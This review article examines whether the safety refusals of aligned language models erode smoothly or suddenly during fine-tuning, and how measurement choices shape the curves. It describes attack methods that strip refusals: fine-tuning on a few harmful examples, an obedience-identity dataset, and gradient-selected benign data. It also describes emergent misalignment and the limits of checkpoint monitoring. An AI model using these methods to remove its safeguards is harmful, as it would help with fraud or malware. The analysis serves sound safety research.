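# Safety collapse during fine-tuning of aligned language models: smooth or sudden onset?

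## What happens when an aligned model is fine-tuned, and what is in dispute

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller dataset, usually to improve it at one task or give it a particular style. Companies and researchers do this routinely because it costs far less than training a model from scratch. It can also damage the model's safety behaviour. A model trained to refuse requests for help with fraud or malware, for example, may comply with them after fine-tuning, sometimes after very little further training and sometimes when the new data contained nothing harmful. Researchers call this safety degradation or, when little of the refusal behaviour remains, safety collapse. They agree that it happens but disagree about whether safety declines smoothly as training goes on or holds for a while and then drops suddenly.

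### From alignment training to fine-tuning

A language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by choosing tokens according to those probabilities. Its weights, typically billions of numbers, determine how it computes them. Pre-training adjusts the weights until the model predicts a very large body of text well, but that goal does not favour refusing dangerous requests, so developers add alignment training. In instruction tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), providers typically get their models to refuse by using RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which learns from such comparisons without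 a separate reward model.

Given a harmful request, the aligned model assigns a high probability to replies that decline and a low probability to replies that comply. Both probabilities depend on the same weights, which any later training will alter.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out the usual objective of that later training. Each example i consists of a system prompt s (standing instructions to the model), a user's message u and a target answer a. With θ for the original weights, the training looks for the weight change Δθ that minimises

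Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

that is, for the change that makes the target answers as probable as possible. The sum has no term for refusals. Unless the dataset itself contains harmful requests with refusals as their answers, nothing in the objective rewards the model for keeping them.

Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a handful of harmful examples, or on an ordinary harmless dataset, could weaken the refusals of two leading models of 2023. The problem persists in later models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), models that had complied with none of the harmful test requests complied with more than 52% of them after full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, even when the experimenters picked the examples whose training signal conflicted least with safety. Explanations vary, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* collects several: alignment may shape only the first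 few tokens of a reply, it may depend on a sparse set of weights, or the aligned model may sit in a "safe basin", a region of weight settings that fine-tuning pushes it out of.

### Batches, steps, epochs and the learning rate

Training changes the weights in small updates called gradient steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the error on their target answers (the gradient), and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers the error. The learning rate controls the size of the shift. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch, so the number of steps is the number of examples divided by the batch size, rounded up, times the number of epochs.

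The smallest attack by Qi and colleagues on an open model used 10 examples in batches of 10 for 5 epochs, which gives 5 steps. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained for one epoch on 5,400 examples in batches of 128, which gives 43 steps, the last on a partly filled batch. "A few steps" and "a few examples" are separate claims, because the longer run processed 108 times as many examples, counting repeats, in fewer than nine times as many steps (own calculation).

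The number of steps alone is a poor measure of how much a model has been trained, because a step at a higher learning rate moves the weights further. Theorists instead use training time, t, which is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Twenty steps at one learning rate and forty at half that rate count as the same amount of training, which is roughly right as long as the steps are small. The learning rate can also change the outcome. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut it to 0.03 of its original value for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. Comparing two curves plotted against steps therefore requires knowing the learning rate used for each.

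### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula: the model replaces each weight matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA,

where B and A are narrow matrices and γ is a constant. B starts at zero, so the model is at first unchanged. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers; LoRA with a rank of 16 (the width of B and the height of A) adjusts 131,072, less than 1% as many (own calculation).

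Thinking Machines found that LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on the training task for small and medium-sized datasets, provided that its learning rate was about ten times higher. However, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different internal structure. Equal task performance is therefore weak evidence that safety will change in the same way under both methods, and a safety curve measured with LoRA may not apply to full fine-tuning.

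### How researchers measure safety

Experimenters test for lost refusals by giving the model harmful requests and scoring its replies. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. A second model, GPT-4, used the policy, the request and a scoring guide to rate each reply from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Qi and colleagues reported both the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of replies that scored 5. These measures can differ because an average of 3 can come from replies that all score near 3 or from an even split between flat refusals and full compliance.

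Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, the paper at the centre of the dispute, also report an average score on a scale from 1 to 5, using 520 requests from the public AdvBench collection and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Their scores show how much the training method can matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on 100 harmless-looking examples that earlier researchers had selected for their damaging effect. The average rose from 1.11 to 3.70 under full fine-tuning, but only to 1.18 under LoRA. After training on a set of risky financial advice, LoRA had the higher average, 4.71 against 3.82 for full fine-tuning. The comparison is not clean, because LoRA ran for three epochs and full fine-tuning for one, and both used the same learning rate, although LoRA works best at a rate ten times higher than full fine-tuning does.

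Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers rather than refuses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) computes it by searching each reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counting every reply without one as a success for the attacker. This method takes little compute and is repeatable, but it counts an incoherent reply the same as a dangerous one. That is a reason to report a judge's score as well, as the paper does.

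Fine-tuning can also cause emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task. In the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025, a model trained to write insecure code expressed hostile aims in unrelated conversations. Harmful requests would not show this clearly, because it concerns what the model does unprompted. Schreiber and Goldstein used 240 neutrally worded sentence openings and had a judge score the models' completions. One opening concerned betrayal by a trusted person. A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun. They count a model as emergently misaligned only if it scores significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code, which excludes the general degradation that any fine-tuning causes.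 By that standard, 2 of the 12 open models they tested showed the effect consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. Lost refusals are far more common, and the two kinds of damage may not follow the same curve.

Judges and phrase lists look at finished text. The theory works with the underlying probabilities, and its measure of damage is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which states how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. Write π₀ for the original model, π for the fine-tuned one, x for a request and y for a possible reply. Then

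D_KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) · log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)].

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between each reply's old and new probability, weighted by the old probability. It is zero if nothing has changed. In a simplified example, there are only two replies, refusing and complying, and the original model refuses with probability 99%. If fine-tuning lowers this to 90%, the divergence is 0.07; at 50% it is 0.64, and at 10% it is 2.2 (own calculation, natural logarithms). Springer and colleagues average the divergence over the requests relevant to a given safety behaviour and treat the average as the amount of alignment lost. The two are exactly equal only if the original model already replied just as its developers intended, an assumption they call idealised and relax in an appendix.

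### The dispute over the curve

Springer and colleagues argue that the "perceived sudden failure is actually a smooth quartic". They mean that, early in fine-tuning and under certain geometric conditions, the alignment loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. If a loss follows t⁴ exactly, its value a tenth of the way to a given point is one ten-thousandth of its value at that point, and its value halfway there is one sixteenth (own calculation). Someone watching would see almost no change for a long time and then a steep rise, even though the loss grew smoothly throughout.

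The same paper cites evidence that could suggest a sudden onset. It describes models that "remain stable for several steps before rapid failure onset", and an experiment in which altering one particular 3% of the weights destroyed safety while altering a random 3% hardly mattered. Springer and colleagues use these findings to argue against the idea that damage builds up in proportion to training. They are reasonable evidence for that argument, but they don't show whether the onset is smooth or sudden. A real threshold would produce the same stable stretch as quartic growth, and the weight experiment did not measure change over time. The paper's own experiments don't settle the question either, because they compare finished models across datasets and do not follow the loss from step to step.

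Researchers often describe emergent misalignment in terms of phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing at a definite temperature. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) calls such transitions "by now an established empirical phenomenon" in alignment fine-tuning, based mainly on a 2025 study by Turner and colleagues in which the model acquired the misaligned direction within a narrow window of steps. That description looks premature, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no reproducible transition inside the model that consistently predicted when misalignment would begin. The paper also found that misaligned models recovered almost at once when given a few good examples, but traced most of that abruptness to differences in the length of the training responses.

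Other papers describe a steady decline. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the attack success rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from near zero to almost 100% within 20 epochs on harmful data, which the paper calls "gradual erosion". *The Geometry of Forgetting* derives a law that is quadratic in the size of the weight change, not in training time t. This is compatible with a quartic law in t, because if the weight change that matters for safety grows as t², a loss proportional to its square grows as t⁴.

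Whether the onset is smooth or sudden matters in practice because it affects how much warning monitoring can give before safety is lost. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) points out that signals such as the error on the training task largely fail to reveal misalignment, so developers have to save checkpoints, which are copies of the model made during training, and test those. Suppose their test can detect damage once it reaches one sixteenth of the level they consider unacceptable. If damage grows in proportion to training time, the test detects it after one sixteenth of the time it takes to reach that level. If damage grows exactly as the fourth power of training time, the test detects it halfway through. If there is a sharp threshold, the test may detect nothing until the damage is done. With fourth-power growth,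 detection leaves 20 steps in which to stop if the run would reach the unacceptable level at step 40, but only two or three if it would do so at step 5 (own calculation).

Such monitoring has worked, but unevenly. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the model stayed level with its secure-code counterpart until step 8 of about 40 and then "degrades sharply". By then it had learned 93% of the task, so stopping there would have lost little task performance. But the last safe checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 depending on the model and the run. For one model it moved from step 24 to step 12 when only the random seed changed, so a stopping point from one run is a poor guide to the next. Nghiem and colleagues tracked the model's internal activations every 10 steps. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, their alarm went off by the time misaligned answers passed 6%; in the other four it came late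 or not at all. Those runs used LoRA. Under full fine-tuning, the size of the internal shift had already levelled off by step 10, so it no longer indicated how far the damage had progressed.

Springer and colleagues propose a more ambitious approach. They would estimate before training how strongly the curvature of the task will bend the weights towards safety-critical directions, then track movement in those directions during training. If the quartic law holds, this could give warning while the visible damage is still tiny. They concede that the required curvature analysis currently takes too much computation to be practical.

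## What "sudden" can mean, and how the choice of measure creates it

Papers on lost refusals use "rapid", "sharp", "sudden" and "threshold" almost interchangeably. Springer and colleagues, for example, support a single argument with both a "sharp drop off" within five gradient steps and models that hold steady for several steps before they fail. The five-step figure shows that the drop took very little training, but not the shape of the curve, and the steady period only shows when the decline began. To tell a sudden decline from a gradual one, we would also need to compare the length of the decline with the length of the steady period before it.

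### Four properties of a curve

Suppose an experimenter plots a measure of damage against training time. The onset is the last point where the measure cannot be distinguished from its starting value. The decline ends where the measure stops getting worse.

Collapse is rapid if the decline ends after few steps or few examples, whatever the shape of the curve. A decline that follows a straight line from the first step and ends at the fifth is rapid but has none of the other properties. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe something close to this in *GradShield*. They fine-tuned three open models on 100 examples and recorded which token each model ranked as the most likely start of its reply to harmful requests. Before training, it was "I", as in "I cannot", for every request in the two Llama models and for about 85% of requests in Qwen2.5-7B. The share of requests with "I" ranked first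 began to fall as training began. "Sure" had replaced "I" within 10 to 15 steps in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and within 20 to 25 in Llama-2-7B.

Onset is delayed if the measure stays at its starting value for a stretch before it gets worse, though it may then worsen gradually. A clear example comes from research on abilities, not safety. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested models during pre-training on MMLU, an exam with four options per question. Accuracy stayed at about 25%, the level expected from guessing, until the error on the pre-training text had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. A delay also depends on the test, because a more sensitive one may detect change where a coarser one detects none.

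Onset is sudden if the decline takes a small fraction of the training time before it. There is no agreed cut-off for "small", but any reasonable one would include a model that stays safe for 1,000 steps and collapses over the next 50, a ratio of 0.05. Such a collapse is not rapid, since it took 1,050 steps, and the curve need not contain a jump. Sudden onset is always delayed, because the stretch before the decline must be much longer than the decline itself.

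A curve is discontinuous if it jumps from one value to another without taking the values in between, however often the experimenter samples it. For example, if a model complies with one more of 100 test requests every ten steps, its attack success rate rises in 100 small jumps over 1,000 steps. The curve is discontinuous even though the collapse is not rapid, delayed or sudden.

Changing a constant learning rate affects how rapid a collapse is, but not how sudden its onset is. Cutting the rate to a tenth stretches a five-step collapse to about fifty steps, so it may no longer count as rapid, although the model goes through the same changes. The stretch before the decline also becomes ten times longer, so the ratio that defines a sudden onset stays the same. This holds only while the learning rate is constant, and many runs begin with a warm-up, during which it climbs from zero. If it climbs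 linearly, training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates so far, grows as the square of the number of steps. Damage proportional to training time then starts flat and bends upwards when plotted against steps (own calculation).

### Why the probabilities themselves cannot jump

A language model computes its output probabilities through a long chain of multiplications, additions and functions such as the exponential. Each of these operations is continuous, so the probabilities are continuous in the weights, meaning that a small enough change in the weights changes the probabilities by as little as we like. Springer and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the model can be differentiated three times. They also treat training as a gradient flow, an idealised process with infinitely small steps in which the weights θ(t) follow an unbroken path. Along such a path, the probability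 of a given reply, π(y|x; θ(t)), cannot go from 90% to 10% without passing through every value in between. The same is true of its logarithm, since the model gives every reply a probability above zero, and of the KL divergence from the original model.

Continuity does not limit how steep the curve can be. A probability can fall from 90% to 10% in a thousandth of the run and still be continuous, so a sudden onset remains possible. Continuity can also fail in mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open models. These models pass each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, which they choose by ranking scores. When two sub-networks swap places in the ranking, the output can jump even though the weights have hardly changed.

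If a curve for an ordinary model does show a jump, the training steps may have been too large. Training moves in discrete steps, and one big step can carry a model across a steep part of the curve. An experimenter can check for this by testing several blends of the weights from before and after the step, or by repeating the run at a lower learning rate. If a drop that happened in one step is spread over ten steps at a tenth of the learning rate, the underlying curve was continuous and the original steps were too coarse to show it. Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a change look sudden, even when the individual steps were small. The remaining possibility is that the measure itself turns a continuous change into a jump.

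The term "phase transition" implies more than any of this. In statistical physics, it means a point, such as a temperature, at which a material's free energy stops being a smooth function. For a finite number of particles, each with a finite number of states, the free energy comes from the logarithm of a finite sum of positive exponentials, which is smooth everywhere. A true phase transition therefore exists only in the limit of infinitely many particles. A glass of water holds so many molecules that its difference from this limit is undetectable, but in small simulated systems the difference is easy to see. Physicists who run these simulations repeat them at increasing sizes and check that the change becomes narrower.

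Papers on fine-tuning mostly use the term for something weaker, such as a peak in gradient size or a fast turn in an internal quantity called an order parameter. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) is more careful than most. It states that a step-like curve in task performance does not imply a phase transition in the physical sense, and it calls for continuous measurements of the model's internals. It still reports discontinuous behaviour, but if a measurement depends continuously on the weights, an apparent jump can only be a change too fast for the training steps or checkpoints to resolve.

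### From refusal margins to the attack success rate

The attack success rate converts smooth changes into jumps. To see how, it helps to define a refusal margin for each harmful request x:

m(x) = log π(refusal | x) − log π(compliance | x).

A positive margin means that the model assigns a higher probability to refusing than to complying. Under greedy decoding, a common test setting, the model always writes the most probable next token, so its reply to a given request never varies. In the simplified case of one possible refusal and one possible compliant reply, the model refuses while the margin is above zero and switches to complying at the single moment the margin falls below zero.

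The first few tokens of a reply seem to decide, in most cases, whether the model refuses. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that current alignment methods mainly change the probabilities of those tokens. If so, a small shift that makes "Sure" slightly more likely than "I" as the first token can change the whole answer, because little in the later tokens would bring the model back to refusing.

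A model can lose much of its margin before its greedy reply changes. If its probability of refusing falls from 99% to 90%, the margin falls by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.2 (own calculation), but the greedy reply is still the same refusal.

If training lowers the margin of every request in a set by the same amount, the attack success rate at any moment is the share of requests whose original margin was smaller than the amount lost so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that a binary benchmark measures the probability that a hidden continuous score lies above a threshold, and that this probability can change sharply even if the scores shift smoothly.

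Suppose the original margins are spread evenly from 1 to 3 and the amount lost reaches 1 at step 10. The first request flips then, and the last flips when the amount lost reaches 3. The table compares three ways the amount lost might grow (own calculation).

| Margin lost after s steps | First flip | Last flip | Length of decline ÷ time before it | Attack success rate at step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
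| s/10 | step 10 | step 30 | 2.0 | 10% |
| (s/10)² | step 10 | step 17.3 | 0.73 | 22% |
| (s/10)⁴ | step 10 | step 13.2 | 0.32 | 54% |

In every row the margins fall from the first step, but the attack success rate stays at zero for ten steps because no request starts with a margin smaller than 1, so the delay comes from the measure. How sudden the decline looks depends on the growth law. With the fourth power, the decline takes about a third as long as the delay before it. However, the quartic law concerns the KL divergence. If it holds, the margin would fall roughly as the square of training time, so the middle row is the better guide.

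The spread of the margins matters as much as the growth law. If the largest margin is R times the smallest and the loss grows as the power p of training time, the ratio in the fourth column is R^(1/p) − 1. With margins between 1 and 1.2, all the flips happen between steps 10 and 12 even under linear growth, a ratio of 0.2, which is more sudden than the fourth-power row. With margins between 0.1 and 3, fourth-power growth gives a ratio of 1.3, which few people would call sudden (own calculation). An experimenter therefore cannot infer the growth law from a plot of attack success rate over time without also knowing how the margins were distributed before training.

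How often the model is tested also affects how sudden the change looks. With a test every five steps, the fourth-power run gives 0% at step 10 and 100% at step 15, which looks like a jump. With a test every ten steps, the square and the fourth power both give 0% at step 10 and 100% at step 20, so the data cannot distinguish them. The number of requests limits how low a compliance rate the test can detect. A model that complies with 3% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of refusing all of 100 randomly drawn ones, so a score of zero on 100 requests cannot exclude a rate of up to about 3%. With the 520 AdvBench requests that Springer and colleagues used, the limit is about 0.6% (own calculation).

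The decoding method also changes the curve. Many experimenters sample replies in proportion to their probabilities instead of always taking the most probable token (greedy decoding). With sampling, the model in the two-reply case complies 27% of the time at a margin of 1, 50% at zero and 73% at −1, so compliance rises gradually instead of jumping. The imagined model in the table, which looks perfectly safe under greedy decoding, would comply with 13% of requests before any fine-tuning (own calculation). Two laboratories could therefore test the same checkpoints and report different onsets.

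Averaging across runs can make a sudden change look gradual. If ten runs each collapse within a single step, one at step 5, one at step 10 and so on up to step 50, their mean climbs steadily over 45 steps. This matters in practice because the last safe checkpoint varied widely between Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

### The "mirage" argument and the replies to it

The idea that a measure can make a change look sharp became prominent in a debate about emergent abilities, which small language models lack and larger ones seem to acquire all at once. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that much of this sharpness comes from how researchers score the answers.

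A model's prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly too. Many tests, however, give credit only if every token is right. For an answer of L tokens, treated as independent, the chance of success is roughly p^L. With five tokens, a rise in p from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from 3% to 33% to 77% (own calculation). Multiple-choice tests can also hide gradual improvement, because they give full credit when the right option has the highest probability and none otherwise. A model whose probability for the right option rises from 10% to 24% may therefore score no better.

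Schaeffer and colleagues tested this first on arithmetic problems, where the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 models rose sharply with size for answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by how many digits would need correcting, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models, which had seemed incapable, did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the emergent abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled by hand appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Finally, they produced "emergence" on purpose by training image-compression networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, then counting only the images with an error below a chosen cut-off. For some cut-offs, the count rose abruptly.

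These results show that the choice of metric can make a gradual change look sharp, and very probably did so in many published cases. Some sharp changes may still be real, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly say they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Du and colleagues gave the most direct reply. They trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion weights and plotted the results against pre-training error instead of model size. On MMLU and its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the flat stretch and the turning point remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability of the correct answer. The Brier score, which is also continuous and measures the error in the model's probabilities, kept improving before the turning point, but Du and colleagues caution that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance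 on the task. Their results show that a delay can remain after a change of metric, but they are weaker evidence of a sudden change, because performance rose only gradually after the turning point.

Smooth averages can also hide runs that ended in quite different states. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ in their random seed and finds that on some tasks the results fall into separate clusters, with few models in between. To check whether the scoring caused the clusters, the paper replaced exact match with the largest error on any single token, which varies continuously. The clusters remained for addition problems. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

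The mirage argument's point about multiple-choice scoring applies almost unchanged to lost refusals, because greedy decoding also depends on which option has the highest probability. Its point about long answers applies less well. An addition is wrong if any digit is wrong, whereas a refusal often depends on one or two early tokens, so the errors do not compound in the same way. Sparse sampling is easier to fix in fine-tuning, where an experimenter can save a checkpoint at every step, than in studies of model size, where each new point on the curve requires training another model.

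A benchmark score is a proxy for an ability, and a finer score is usually a better proxy, but compliance with a harmful request is itself the harm. A developer whose model refuses at step 10 and complies at step 14 has a real problem, even if the probabilities changed gradually in between. The mirage argument therefore undermines only the inference from a steep rise in attack success rate to a sudden change inside the model. The change in behaviour is still real. Tracking the underlying margin can help with monitoring, because an early fall can give developers warning before the model's replies change.

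### Measuring probabilities and behaviour together

Recording log-probabilities and behaviour in the same run is the obvious way to test whether a measure has created a sudden onset, and several papers from 2026 do some of this. Judges' scores can't replace log-probabilities, even when they look continuous. Hu and colleagues report both an attack success rate and the average of harmfulness scores that GPT-4.1 assigned on a scale from 1 to 5. If every refusal scored 1 and every other reply scored 5, success rates of 98%, 75% and 16% would give averages of 4.92, 4.00 and 1.64 (own calculation). The reported averages are 4.96, 3.75 and 1.31. The average score therefore mostly reflects the share of requests that the model answered, and it has the same thresholds.

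The attack success rate in that paper has another weakness. The list of phrases that mark a reply as a refusal includes "do not" and "will not", which can easily occur in a reply that gives harmful instructions. Such a reply would count as safe, so the measured onset would come later than the actual one.

Cut-offs cause similar problems in research on emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) followed the usual practice of having a judge model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100. Coherent answers that scored below 30 counted as misaligned. The judge used only about ten different values, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score. The rate also depends on the questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions but in only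 6% on a broader set of 48.

Nadaf therefore relied mainly on a log-probability margin. For each question, he took one misaligned and one aligned answer of similar length and measured how much more probable the model found the misaligned one. He then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, and separately on the same code presented as teaching material. The judged rates of misalignment did not clearly distinguish the two, reaching 1.8% to 5.2% for insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version, the reverse of what earlier work would suggest. The margin separated them at the first training step. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the first update on insecure code pushed the model harder towards the misaligned answer than the first update on educational code.

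The change was small, about 7% of the push that both datasets had in common. A first update on ordinary chat data moved the margin in the same direction as insecure code did, and slightly more. Movement in the margin is therefore an early signal, but it also occurs with harmless data, so a monitor that raised an alarm at any movement would interrupt a lot of harmless training.

Nadaf also measured the margin at six checkpoints up to step 375. The push at the first step predicted which prompts would move most later, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. The size of the predicted movement was almost the same at step 20 as at step 375. That part of the change was complete early and did not accelerate, which is hard to reconcile with a long period of little change followed by a steep rise. The result comes from one model and concerns emergent misalignment, so it may not hold for refusals.

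Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, compared the two kinds of measure in finished models. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. The average log-probability per token shifted towards misaligned answers by 0.45 in the medical model, 0.47 in the financial model and 0.41 in the sports model. The medical model gave misaligned replies 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. The medical model had therefore shifted further than the sports model but misbehaved slightly less often. Haseeb and Tahir warn that the log-probability measure does not directly estimate how often a model misbehaves. Their scoring method may partly explain the mismatch, because they scored all three models on fixed answers written by the medical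 model, and these may suit that model better than the others.

Hu and colleagues provide the closest comparison over time for refusals, plotting both measures against fine-tuning steps. Their safety score is the model's raw score for "I" minus its raw score for "Sure" at the start of the reply. This equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it is a refusal margin for the first token. They chose it because their method needs the gradient of a safety measure, and the attack success rate has no gradient.

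Hu and colleagues report that in all three models the margin began to drop when the attack success rate began to rise. In the worked example above, by contrast, the margin falls for ten steps before the first reply changes. Some requests may have had margins close to zero from the start, which is plausible because Llama-3.1-8B already complied with 4% of the test requests before fine-tuning. Alternatively, the margin itself may have stayed flat for a while, in which case the delay was real and did not come from the measure. Hu and colleagues describe the pattern from their plots and give no figure for the lag, so we cannot tell which explanation is right. There was little room for a lag in any case, because one pass through 100 examples takes 13 steps with their usual batch size of 8, and two of the three models had switched from "I" to "Sure" in about that time (own calculation).

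A first-token margin can also mislead. When Hu and colleagues changed the harmful training answers to begin with "I can help with this", the fine-tuned model complied with every test request, although "I" had previously signaled refusal. The score still moved in the expected direction, but its zero point no longer marked the switch from refusing to complying. Models that reason before answering pose a related problem. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains such models to reason about safety, then measures, token by token, how far their output probabilities differ from those of the original model. On safety prompts, the difference stays high well beyond the opening tokens. An experimenter would have to compute the margin for such models over whole replies, because the first token may be a poor indicator of whether the model will eventually refuse.

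## Reports of collapse within a few steps or examples

The view that refusals can collapse within a few steps rests mainly on three papers from 2023 and 2024. The papers are not fully independent, because they share an author, use Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat as their main model, and use the same 100 harmful training examples. Together they leave little doubt that collapse can be rapid. They provide much less evidence about whether it is delayed or sudden, because the experimenters mostly tested the model only before and after training.

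### Harmful examples and a new identity

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complied. The requests came from a public collection that the AI developer Anthropic had gathered for safety testing. Training ran for five epochs in batches of 10. With 10 examples (5 gradient steps), the harmfulness rate on their 330 test requests rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. The rate reached 80.3% with 50 examples (25 steps) and 80.0% with 100 examples (50 steps).

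GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after five epochs of fine-tuning on 10 examples, which cost less than 20 cents. The number of steps is unknown because OpenAI ran the fine-tuning on its own servers and let customers choose only the number of epochs. Five epochs on 10 examples would take 5 steps with a batch size of ten, or 50 with a batch size of one (own calculation).

The Llama-2 results of 50% at step 5 and 80% at steps 25 and 50 come from separate runs on different datasets, so they do not form a single curve. By step 5, the smallest run had trained on the same 10 examples five times, while the largest had trained on 50 different ones once. The results do suggest that the damage levelled off at about 80%. Qi and colleagues also varied the number of epochs in the 100-example attack and found that it made little difference. On Llama-2, however, even one epoch of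 that attack takes 10 steps, twice as many as the entire 10-example attack, so varying the epochs could not show how the decline began.

In another attack, Qi and colleagues used no harmful text. They wrote 10 conversations in which the model takes on a new identity defined by obedience and carries out harmless requests. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. This time they reported harmfulness rates for several training lengths, and both models started at zero. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 7.3% after 3 epochs, 49.1% after 5 and 87.3% after 10. Llama-2's was 54.2%, 72.1% and 68.2% at the same points.

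For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate rose by about 2 percentage points per epoch up to the third epoch, by 21 per epoch over the next two, and by 8 per epoch after that (own calculation). This is the best sign of a delayed onset in the paper's main results, although many different curves could fit the three data points. Llama-2 shows no such delay. Its batch held all 10 examples, so each epoch was a single step, and any stable period must have ended before the third step. Qi and colleagues also trained for one epoch, but their results table starts at three epochs.

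Qi and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models with the same obedience instructions used in training. The original models had refused every harmful request under those instructions, so the training did cause the change, but these rates may not apply to the fine-tuned models in ordinary use.

### Harmless data

Qi and colleagues also trained both models for one epoch on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 everyday requests with answers. Llama-2's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 5.5% to 31.8%. After training on Dolly, a similar set, the rates were 12.1% for Llama-2 and 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. One epoch of Alpaca takes about 400 steps on Llama-2 with batches of 128 (own calculation). A single test at the end does not show whether the damage came in the first ten steps or built up throughout.

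The damage increased when they raised the learning rate and used smaller batches. They suspect that larger and less stable updates were responsible. Longer training may also explain the damage, because their most extreme setting multiplied the training time by 20 (own calculation). However, they found that adding epochs, which also lengthens training, did not necessarily add harm, which makes their explanation more plausible.

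Safety declined more on requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than on other requests, for both models and every harmless dataset. Models may start complying with some types of request earlier than others, so an overall harmfulness rate can make the decline look more gradual than it is for any one topic.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, looked for the harmless examples that do the most damage. They ranked the examples in Alpaca and Dolly by their similarity to ten harmful ones. One ranking compared the model's internal state at the end of each answer. The other compared gradients. If the model takes one training step on an example z, its error on another example z′ falls by approximately

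η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩,

where η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the error, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is positive when two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A harmless example ranked high if its gradient resembled that of answering harmful requests and differed from that of refusing them.

He et al. trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 top-ranked examples for 25 steps (five epochs in batches of 20). They tested it on the 520 AdvBench requests, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table gives the average attack success rate over five runs.

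| 100 training examples | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| Selected by internal state | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| Selected by gradient | 66.5% | 53.3% |

The best selection of 100 harmless examples was at least as damaging as 100 openly harmful ones, which gave 65.8%.

Many of the selected examples were lists or mathematical exercises. To test whether the format mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in randomly chosen examples as lists, and the attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. This is perhaps the most informative experiment in the paper, because it changed the form of the answers but not the requests.

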